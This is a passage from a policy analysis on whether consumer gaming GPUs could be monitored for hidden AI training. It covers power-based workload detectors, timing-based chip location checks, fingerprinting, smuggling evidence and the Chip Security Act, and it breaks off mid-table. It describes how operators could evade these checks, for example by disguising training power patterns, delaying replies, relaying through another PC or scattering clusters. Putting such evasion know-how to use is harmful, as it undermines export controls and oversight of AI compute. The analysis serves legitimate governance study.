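
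### Checking the same card again

The simplest improvement is to wait for a second alarm from the same card. If errors in different weeks were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging the same card twice would be 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. There would then be about 100 false alarms and 980 true ones, so 91% of the alarms would be correct.

Errors on gaming cards would probably not be independent, because people tend to play the same games week after week. If one game resembled training, its players would keep setting off the alarm. If a tenth of the false alarms came from habits like this, about 10,000 innocent owners would be flagged every time, and repeating the test, however many times, would not raise the share of correct alarms much above 9%.

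Checking how many hours a week each card does tensor-core work would help more than repeating the same test. A hidden cluster would probably run day and night, because idle cards waste money, while few people play games for 150 hours a week. If only 1% of the wrongly flagged cards had done that much tensor-core work, about 1,000 false alarms would remain, and half of all alarms would be right. The weekly totals in the example report already include the figures for this check. An owner could stay below the limit by running the cards for less time, but would then need more cards to do the same work.

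| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, at the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured | 989 | 3.06 million | 0.03% |
| One check, 99% detection and 0.1% false positives | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Two checks, with a tenth of false alarms recurring | 980 | 10,100 | 9% |
| One check plus 150 hours of heavy work a week | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
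| Two checks with independent errors | 980 | 100 | 91% |

Longer observation also makes disguise harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated data centres, where the power used by a large training run typically rises and falls about once a second. The strongest disguise they tried hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale experiments, training with this disguise took nearly twice as much computation or more. But the detector responds to this rhythm in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger it. It also needs at least two meter readings a second, while household smart meters usually record one every 15 or 30 minutes.

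Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested repeated checks on a real GPU. The detector was trained on permitted work on one H200 and raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive measurements differed from that work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate might be tolerable for a server, but a gaming card used 20 hours a week would produce about two false alarms a week. These rates are uncertain because they rest on a single false alarm.

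The method also needs recordings of everything the GPU is allowed to do. Kimpson's data-centre GPU had three permitted activities: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. When the recordings left out idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle. A gaming PC might run hundreds of programs, and any new game or update could look suspicious until someone had recorded it. The owner couldn't be trusted to make the recordings, because any training they contained could cause the detector to treat later training as permitted.

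All these checks would require the regulator to keep a history for each card. At two bytes per reading, sending Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings for every second of a 40-hour week would take about 2.6 MB per card, compared with 192 bytes for the example report. For 100 million cards, the readings would total about 260 terabytes a week. The card could instead run the classifier itself and send only the result, but then the owner must not be able to alter the classifier. Detailed readings also pose a privacy risk. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) describes using power measurements to identify which video clip a GPU was showing.

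### Looking for many cards in one place

Requiring flags from several cards at one address would reduce false alarms more than checking each card repeatedly. Suppose the 1,000 hidden cards are in ten clusters of 100, and a regulator investigates only addresses with at least ten flagged cards. At 99% detection, all ten clusters would almost certainly qualify. A household with two cards could never reach that threshold. Ten independent false alarms in one week would be practically impossible even at an innocent site with 100 cards.

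The errors at one site might have a common cause, however. An internet café could have 100 PCs running the same new game, and a film studio could have 100 cards rendering the same scene. A university laboratory could be training models openly. Still, there are far fewer such places than households, so inspectors could visit them or ask the owners to register. A false alarm would also affect a business or an institution rather than someone's home.

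The rule would miss cards spread across many homes, an arrangement that suits some reinforcement learning even over slow connections. Traffic records might show that the cards were working together, if internet providers kept the records and the regulator could link them to particular cards.

To apply the rule, the regulator would need to know which cards were at the same address, and neither the example report nor a register of owners would reliably show that. The operator of a hidden cluster would want to make 100 cards in one warehouse look like 100 cards in 100 homes, so the regulator would need evidence of location that the operator could not falsify.

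## How could anyone know where a consumer card is?

Internet addresses are weak evidence of which cards share a building, because an operator can route traffic through a computer somewhere else. Export-control researchers have a stronger method for data-centre chips, which is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a message. At best, this can show roughly which city a chip is near, but not which building it is in. It also depends on a key that outsiders can't check on a gaming card. Sales records, court cases and electricity meters can expose some large clusters without any data from the chips.

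### Timing the reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed the timing method for AI chips in 2024. In its simplest form, a check goes like this:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, to make sure that the reply came from this chip and not a stand-in.
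4. The landmark converts the time between challenge and reply into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.
5. Other landmarks do the same.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond.

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark.

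One landmark places the chip within a circle on the map, and several place it in the area where their circles overlap. Suppose a Malaysian company has bought an accelerator that it is not allowed to send to China. A landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 15 ms, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so this reply alone rules out China. If a landmark in Bangkok gets a reply in 14 ms, the chip is also within 1,400 km of Bangkok, which rules out Java and most of the rest of Indonesia.

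A congested router, an indirect cable route, or an owner who deliberately delays the reply can slow a message down, which makes the circle larger. If a chip 100 km from the landmark takes 40 ms to reply, the delay shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that a chip is far away, although a quick one does prove that it is near. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that an owner who slowed every reply would produce a suspiciously large area, perhaps the whole globe, which could alert a regulator.

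The time a landmark measures also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, so if signing took 5 ms, it would add 500 km to the radius. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design note with no named author that shares its title with the IAPS paper, avoids this by having the chip prove its identity first. Each landmark then times a series of short messages called pings, typically 20, and uses the fastest. According to the note, most GPUs cannot manage the exchange alone, so the server's main processor has to handle it. That processor must be able to pass on the GPU's signed messages but not create them, or it could keep answering after someone removed the GPU.

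Making a chip look closer than it is takes more effort. Internet traffic rarely follows the straightest route, so circles based on the speed of light are much larger than they need to be. Under the design note's proposal, landmarks would ping one another to work out the greatest distance a signal normally covers in a given delay. This makes the circles smaller, but an owner with a private fibre line could get a shorter delay than normal and make the chip look closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists this among the known attacks, and adds that anyone who takes control of a landmark can invent the times.

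### How precise the tests have been

Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, as landmarks, so a verifier might not need to build its own. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary", and neither source gives its precision. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the start-up's plan for a harder test, in which independent experts would attack claims about where two H100 servers are running. The start-up plans to publish the results even if the attacks succeed.

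Nvidia has its own version, which TRT World describes as an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia expected to release it first for Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says the software can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately by late 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported in October 2026 that the company had not yet released it. Nvidia explains that Fleet Intelligence, which came out in May, groups GPUs into "compute zones" according to where their operators enrolled them.

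*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives more detailed figures from tests that located rented GPUs. The tests timed messages to the host computer, with no signature from the chip, so the results show how well network timing can locate a computer, but not how well a chip can prove its identity.

| Test | Landmarks | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|
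| H100 demonstration | Google servers | None given |
| Nvidia's software | Nvidia's servers | Country |
| Alpay and Alpay, first test | 30 | Smallest circle 3,168 km in radius |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed data centre |
| European study cited in the design note | 80 | About 100 km |

The differences depend heavily on how near the closest landmark is. One landmark got an answer from the B200 in 0.79 ms, which means the B200 was at most 79 km away. In the first test the claimed site was Sofia, and the timings alone could not rule out Reykjavik. The landmarks' registered positions also have to be right. Alpay and Alpay discarded one of 169 results for the B200 because it implied a signal faster than light, which suggests the landmark was not where its operator had registered it.

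Cost is a minor problem. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that 100 to 500 landmarks would cost about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, and that the firmware would cost less than $1 million. Even if checking 100 million gaming cards took ten times as many landmarks, the network would cost at most $1.25 per card a year.

### What happens with a gaming card at home

Nvidia's location software relies on the confidential-computing functions of its data-centre chips. With no way to check a GeForce card's identity, a landmark can time the PC's replies but can't identify the card inside. An owner could leave an old computer in Ohio to answer the pings and send the RTX 5090 to Shenzhen.

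A hardware fingerprint might replace the key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses the differences to identify a GPU. A program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they update it varies from chip to chip. The server sends a starting number that changes the race, so an owner can't replay an old answer. In tests on 24 H200s, the program identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time when it used the better match of two runs.

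Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so if the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 ms, or 2,900 km. Tee and Happel warn that an adversary could hide a move within that variation, or speed up the program to gain time. They have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

Alpay and Alpay fingerprinted a gaming card, the RTX 5090, by measuring how long each part of it took to reach the card's memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load and differed clearly from that of an RTX PRO 6000. But those are different products with different numbers of processing units, so the test does not show that anyone could tell one RTX 5090 from another, which a regulator would have to do millions of times. Someone would also have to record each card's fingerprint before it was sold, which is no longer possible for cards people already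 own.

A home internet connection makes the circles larger. Cable and telephone lines often add 10 to 30 ms before a message leaves the provider's local network, which adds 1,000 to 3,000 km to the radius. Taking the fastest of 20 pings removes delays from temporary congestion, but not this fixed delay. The verifier could subtract a typical delay, but an owner with a faster line could then move the card some distance without being detected.

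How much this matters depends on where the card is supposed to be. If a landmark in San Francisco gets a reply within 70 ms, the card is within 7,000 km, and all of China is farther away. Most home connections in the western United States could easily reply in that time. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to get a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China, and few home connections are that fast.

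A PC used for 20 hours a week is asleep or switched off the other 88% of the time, and a home router normally blocks unexpected messages from outside. So the card would have to start the location check itself whenever the PC came on. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another computer, would add delay and might make gamers who use one look as if they were hiding something.

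An offline card gives no location. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method can't locate chips during shipping and storage, when diversion often happens. For an accelerator, a long period offline after delivery is suspicious because idle chips cost their owner a lot of money. A gaming card might be offline because it is in a drawer, in a box waiting for a buyer, or in a container bound for Hong Kong. Under the design note, owners would report when they resell a chip or take it out of service, which a company might do reliably but most households would not.

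Satellite positioning would not solve these problems. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake and often don't reach indoors. O'Gara and colleagues mention services that resist faking, such as the authenticated signal from Europe's Galileo satellites, but according to the design note, owners would probably have to install antennas to receive it.

Delay-based checks are least suited to finding clusters of cards. A circle with a radius of 44 km covers about 6,000 square kilometres, enough for a large city and its suburbs, so 100 cards in one warehouse would look much like 100 cards in 100 homes nearby. An operator could make the cards look even more scattered by delaying each card's replies by a different amount. This is the easiest kind of cheating, because the method can only prove that a card is near a landmark, not that two cards are together.

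### GPUs that anyone can see online

Some operators reveal their GPUs by accident. DCGM Exporter is an Nvidia tool that makes a server's GPU readings available to the operator's monitoring system, and many operators have left it open to the internet. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 4,724 Nvidia GPUs this way at internet addresses in China. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), they included 1,156 RTX 4090s and 160 RTX 4090 Ds, a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Anyone who connected could read each GPU's model and unique identifier without a password.

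News coverage focused on 32 B300s, recent data-centre GPUs that require a US export licence, but almost a quarter of the GPUs were RTX 4090s. This is evidence that people in China run gaming cards in servers, since the owner of an ordinary gaming PC has no reason to install DCGM Exporter. It doesn't show what the cards were doing, and nearly 60% of the more than 12,000 GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when observed.

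Lava warned that locating a GPU by its internet address "is not definitive", because a VPN or similar service can make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China. It also said that the scan does not establish that anyone broke export rules. The RTX 4090s in particular may have been sold legally, because Nvidia could sell them freely in China for about a year before the US restrictions of autumn 2023.

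Random errors about the country are probably rare. M-Lab, which runs public tests of internet speed, says the company behind one widely used address database reports 99.8% accuracy by country and 66% by city. If those errors were the only problem, about nine of the 4,724 GPUs would be listed in the wrong country. But the database is less reliable for VPNs, and smugglers are more likely than other people to use them because they want hardware in China to appear to be somewhere else. Lava's figure could therefore easily be too low.

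The scan also finds only servers that operators have left open to the internet. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that Lava had found more than 2,000 such servers belonging to about 300 organisations, some of them with RTX 4090s and 5090s. Lava has urged operators to close off public access, and the servers of those who do will not show up in the next scan. The scan would also have missed any home PC behind a router.

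Nvidia did not deny the findings, but told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed that less than 0.5% of controlled US products had been diverted. That figure provides little information about undetected smuggling.

### Sales records, serial numbers and smuggling cases

Every new card passes through a shop or a distributor, so investigators can also look there. The Micro Center declaration for RTX 5090 buyers is an attempt to record more at the point of sale. Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* relies on a Reddit post by someone who bought a complete PC in Tustin, California. The form collects the buyer's name, address, phone number, email address and government photo ID, along with details of the card's use. Others in the discussion said Micro Center had not asked them to sign one, so it is unclear how many of its shops use the form.

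The form reportedly does not record the card's serial number. Hardwareluxx says investigators could use the serial number to trace an exported card to its buyer. That would work only if the shop had recorded the number elsewhere, perhaps on the receipt. The only penalty listed on the form is that Micro Center may refuse or reverse the sale, although a signed promise could help prosecutors show that a buyer had lied.

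The second-hand market has even fewer records. Tom's Hardware mentions anecdotal reports of people in the United States buying large numbers of used RTX 5090s for cash and testing them with equipment in their cars. Someone who collected 500 cards this way would not appear in any shop's records, and the original buyers would have told the truth when they said they had no plans to export.

Few public smuggling cases involve gaming cards. In the clearest one, Hardwareluxx reports that a man was charged in October 2026 over about $300 million of Nvidia hardware, including RTX 4090s and 5090s, and faces up to 20 years in prison. He has not been convicted, and the report doesn't specify how much of the $300 million was gaming cards. Current cases mostly concern organised shipments, not individual customers, according to Hardwareluxx.

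Organised shipments leave more records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government documents to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought in about half a year. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These methods found public institutions that publish their contracts and companies that file customs papers, but a private buyer of gaming cards may do neither.

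Serial numbers would be more useful if a central register linked each one to an owner, as Avellar and Grunewald propose for exported AI chips. They also suggest that officials could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy or similar office. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from another country in time. The same request might work for a company that had bought 500 RTX 5090s, but it would be unreasonable for a household, which might have only one card and might be away on holiday.

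People can also fake serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Gaming cards add another difficulty because Nvidia supplies the chip, but companies such as Asus and MSI build most of the cards and assign their own serial numbers. When a workshop moves the chip to a new board with more memory, the sticker stays on the old board while the identifier inside the chip moves to the new one, so a useful register would have to record both numbers.

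### Electricity use

A cluster's operator can avoid shops and remove stickers, but the cards still need power. The table compares the power RTX 4090s would draw at 450 watts each with that of an average US home, which draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average over the year. The last column again assumes that the cards run at 30% of peak speed and share the work perfectly.

| Cards | Power | Equivalent in average US homes | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
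|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 kW | 4 | 640 years |
| 100 | 45 kW | 38 | 64 years |
| 1,000 | 450 kW | 375 | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 4.5 MW | 3,750 | 7.7 months |
| 100,000 | 45 MW | 37,500 | 23 days |

Ten cards draw less power than many electric-car chargers, so an electricity company would have little reason to notice them, except perhaps that they ran day and night. A hundred would need more power than an ordinary house connection can supply. A thousand would need a commercial connection, and the electricity company would know its address and who paid the bill. Satellites can reliably detect only sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, or 22,000 cards, so the electricity company's records are the better source for anything smaller.

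Electricity records show how much power a building uses but not what for. A cold store, an indoor farm or a cryptocurrency mine can also draw hundreds of kilowatts around the clock. Heavy, constant use would be a reason to ask what was in the building, and a bulk purchase of graphics cards by the same company would be a much stronger reason.

Electricity records are most useful for detecting the clusters that matter most for training thresholds. Training a large model within a year would take thousands of gaming cards even under perfect conditions, and the operator would have trouble hiding either the purchase or the power supply. If the same cards were spread across thousands of homes, each would use no more electricity than a gaming PC left running, and the electricity company would see nothing unusual. Nor would it notice one person running or fine-tuning a model at home.

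## Which reporting rules have been proposed, and do they cover consumer cards?

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to requiring reports about AI chips, would not cover consumer graphics cards. Its first version would have applied to exports of the two fastest GeForce cards, but the latest published text leaves them out. No version would have required chips to report how much AI work they had done.

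The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already put duties on developers who train very large models, whatever hardware they use. Their thresholds are so high that in practice the laws rarely affect gaming cards.

### The gaming cards in the first bill

In May 2025, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every "covered integrated circuit product" before it is exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country.

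The bill defines the covered products not by brand or model but by export-control class, a code that helps determine whether an item needs a licence. Classes 3A090 and 3A001.z cover chips, while 4A090 and 4A003.z cover computers and other products that contain them. Class 3A090 includes chips whose total processing performance reaches the export threshold of 4,800. The RTX 4090 and 5090 score above that threshold, while slower GeForce cards, including the RTX 4090 D, do not.

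Nvidia's statements support this for the older card, the RTX 4090. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) reports that the company listed it alongside the H100 among the products that would need licences. The RTX 5090 came out later, so its place in the class depends on its score. A maker might classify a card under another number because it also contains encryption, but the bill extended to any "substantially similar" class, which would probably have covered such a card.

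US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Read literally, the bill would therefore have required location verification on a used RTX 5090 before a gamer in Munich could sell it to a neighbour. The requirement would not have applied to resale within the US, because the bill's duties began only when a product went abroad.

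The bill also allowed the Commerce Department to keep a record of each covered product's location and current user. That record would have listed companies for data-centre chips and largely households for RTX 5090s. However, only people with an export licence or similar authorisation would have had to supply the information, and a shop's customers don't normally have one.

Even this version would have covered few gaming cards. Of the 100 million cards assumed earlier, perhaps 1 to 4 million have at least 24 GB of memory, and only some of those are RTX 4090s or 5090s.

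### How the later texts left them out

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July, kept the same classes but let the Commerce Secretary narrow them to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". It also specified that nothing in the bill directed the Secretary to require security mechanisms on other products. The RTX 5090 would have remained covered until the Secretary excluded it.

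By June 2026 the exclusion no longer depended on the Secretary's choice. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add a revised version of the bill to the annual defence bill. The definition still starts from export-control classes, and now includes 5A002.z, a class for products with encryption. It then excludes any product "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The Secretary would have to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

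| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 and 5090 | Covered | Covered, but the Secretary may remove them | Excluded |
| Main requirement for exported chips | Location verification | Location verification | A way to tell whether the chip has been illegally diverted |
| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Workload verification | Commerce must study it | Apparently deleted | Not mentioned |
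| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | No kill switch required | No kill switch required |
| Products inside the United States | Outside the bill's duties, which concern exports | Same | Expressly outside the bill's requirements |

Under the amendment, whether a chip needs a security mechanism can depend as much on its marketing as on its design. Nvidia's driver licence bans the use of GeForce cards in data centres, which gives the company a good argument that it does not market them for that purpose. But the GeForce RTX 5090 has the same chip design as the RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia also sells in a server version. An exporter could therefore need a security mechanism for the server card but not for the RTX 5090. The amendment also does not specify whose marketing counts. If a reseller in Singapore advertised racks of RTX 4090s to AI companies,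 Nvidia could say that it had never marketed them that way.

The amendment's limits on kill switches and hardware changes are weaker than its exclusion of consumer cards. Nothing in it may "be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip. This wording means the amendment doesn't oblige the Secretary to require either one, but it doesn't forbid the Secretary from doing so. Another clause leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers unchanged.

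### Diversion, not usage

A company could comply with the June amendment without any new code on its chips. The amendment allows several mechanisms, including regular audits at the buyer's site and timed messages from a trusted server. A US-headquartered company could also vouch that it still controls and can account for all its chips. The amendment calls this an "attestation", meaning the company's own statement rather than a message signed by a chip.

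The final rule could require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, if a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be or if someone had tampered with it. These reports would concern chips that might be missing, so a chip that stayed in its approved data centre could train a model of any size without triggering one.

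The May 2025 bill would also have directed the Secretary to examine "workload verification methods" within a year of enactment, and to require any additional mechanism judged appropriate within two years of completing that study. On that timetable, about three years after enactment, an exported RTX 5090 could have been required to have a mechanism for verifying the kind of work it was doing.

The July draft appears to remove two subjects from the list of things to study: workload verification and methods for changing how smuggled chips function. The timing is slightly unfortunate, because the workload classifiers described earlier came out only in 2026. The June amendment also omits both subjects, and it changes the original bill's goal of detecting "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" to detecting illegal diversion.

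The Secretary must still consider "any other method" that seems appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and a future Secretary could decide that this includes workload verification. Any resulting requirement under the amendment would apply only to data-centre products abroad, though.

### The deadlines

Under the amendment, the Commerce Department's work starts on the day the bill becomes law. The right-hand column uses 31 December 2026 as an example of that date.

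| Step | Latest date allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exports | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of possible enhancements | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Enhanced mechanisms required, if the Secretary wants them | Two years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

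The department would have 95 days between the deadlines for the proposed and final rules, which is a short time to collect and answer comments from chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign governments. It would repeat the enhancement study every year for three years, so the last study could lead to new requirements as late as the end of 2033.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calls the deadlines far too long and urges the department to beat them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, examined a March 2026 version of the act, but that version had the same one-year limit for the main requirement. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for a visit. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case makes that criticism persuasive.

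The one-year deadline also doesn't guarantee a strong rule. The March text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them only as far as they are consistent with the department's recommendations to Congress, so cautious recommendations in July could lead to a weak rule in December. The Secretary could also waive any requirement, with 30 days' notice to Congress, after deciding, among other things, that it placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

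### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. In November, congressional negotiators began circulating revised text from this and several other chip bills for the annual defence bill, which sets policy for the US armed forces. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the momentum to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which brought new criticism of how the administration had policed chip sales to China. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions.

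On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, accepted the Chip Security Act and two other bills as part of the package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The other two bills restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

When Eastland's report appeared, the negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the package. The sources described the changes to the bills as minimal, so the exclusion of consumer cards has probably survived, but this can't be confirmed without the published text.

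The Chip Security Act is likely to become law because it is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. But it could still be removed. A year earlier, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a different chip bill removed from the defence bill. If the Act does not pass before a new Congress takes office in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

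### The argument over scope

Some supporters describe the bill more broadly than its text does. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs it, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Taken literally, that would include a GeForce card in a traveller's laptop. The June amendment would not cover even an RTX 5090, and other supporters have said from the start that the target is data-centre GPUs.

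The narrower scope is reasonable because data-centre chips can already sign statements about their identity and usually go to companies that an inspector can visit. The largest known smuggling cases also involve servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that people associated with Super Micro allegedly diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than eight times the value of the hardware in the October 2026 case that included RTX 4090s and 5090s.

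The smuggling evidence still gives some reason for concern about consumer cards. The $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China included AD102-series GPUs. Both the RTX 4090 and the L40, a data-centre GPU, use the AD102 chip design. If the amendment becomes law, smugglers would find the gaming card easier to move without a record than the data-centre card. The servers in China with more than a thousand RTX 4090s suggest that buyers would know how to use the gaming cards.

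None of the three texts gives a reason for the narrowing. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, chiefly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, produced the longer deadlines, but offers no evidence. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in a trade group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Demonstrations on data-centre chips have partly answered this objection. The objection is much stronger for gaming cards, because nobody has shown a location check that could identify a particular GeForce card in a particular home.

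Nvidia has objected most strongly to any way of disabling chips remotely. In August 2025 it argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The amendment's clause on kill switches largely addresses that objection, as does its preference for software and firmware over new hardware. That preference would also mean Nvidia doesn't have to redesign chips already in production.

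### What Nvidia and the Commerce Department already require

Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the products are still there. According to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software is meant to let the providers verify which GPUs they have, and where, when BIS audits them.

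Before this, Nvidia had reportedly required the software only of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia has leverage over neoclouds because they need its next generation of chips to stay in business. A sales executive at one Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the software "by all means" if that helped get GPUs approved. Nvidia has much less leverage over someone who has already bought a GeForce card from a shop.

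Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia earlier resisted calls for tracking devices in its hardware by insisting that it did not install secret ones. The announcement seems at odds with that resistance. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with the statement about secret devices, because operators install it themselves and can read its source code, but customers who must install it to buy chips have little choice.

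The new requirement has large gaps even for data-centre GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 of them. That is about one in 200, based on Epoch AI's figure of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The rule will raise the number, but it does not apply to US providers or to companies that run their own chips without renting them out. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Smugglers will not install the software, so at most it can show that an enrolled GPU has stopped reporting.

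Nvidia has not announced any plan to share Fleet Intelligence's usage measurements with a government, and the stated purpose is to verify identity and location. Nvidia has also reportedly told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their computing services to customers outside China. Nvidia would need the providers' sales records to check this, because tensor-core activity does not show who was renting the GPU. None of this applies to gaming cards, which the software does not support.

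A new government rule comes closer to covering consumer cards. BIS issued it to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries, and it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered products are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists nearly all of class 3A090 and all of 4A090 among the covered products.

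Those classes included the RTX 4090 and 5090 in the first Chip Security Act, so on a plain reading the rule could cover a foreign data centre full of gaming cards. Twelve million points is about 760 H100s, 1,800 RTX 5090s or 2,270 RTX 4090s, and the cards can be spread over several data centres that share the work. Either set of RTX cards could draw about a megawatt, while the H100s would use less power for the same score.

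Under this rule, BIS expects an exporter to obtain and keep evidence of how the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. Nobody has to show what the chips computed. A gamer's PC is not a data centre, so its owner has no obligations under the rule.

### Licences for chips

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, proposed something stricter. He said he would introduce a bill to make it possible to check that exported chips were where their licences said they should be, and to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under the export rules.

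The Chip Security Act, which Foster supported when Huizenga introduced it, keeps the first part. The second part became weaker at each stage. The May 2025 bill would only have required the Commerce Department to study ways of changing how smuggled chips function, and the later versions state that nothing in them directs the department to require a kill switch.

Foster was concerned about smuggled AI chips, not home PCs. But if Congress had applied his idea to every chip in the original export classes, an RTX 5090 sold in Germany might have needed a valid licence before it could display an image. Such a licence would have restricted the card's use without reporting how it was used.

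### A treaty with a size limit

Treaty proposals come closest to covering large groups of gaming cards, because some set a threshold for total computing power instead of listing products. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would require countries to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. The draft's definition of an AI chip could include hardware repurposed for AI, so a cluster of gaming cards could count.

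How many cards that means depends on what is counted.

| Measure | RTX 4090s equal to 16 H100s | RTX 5090s equal to 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit training speed | 96 | 75 |
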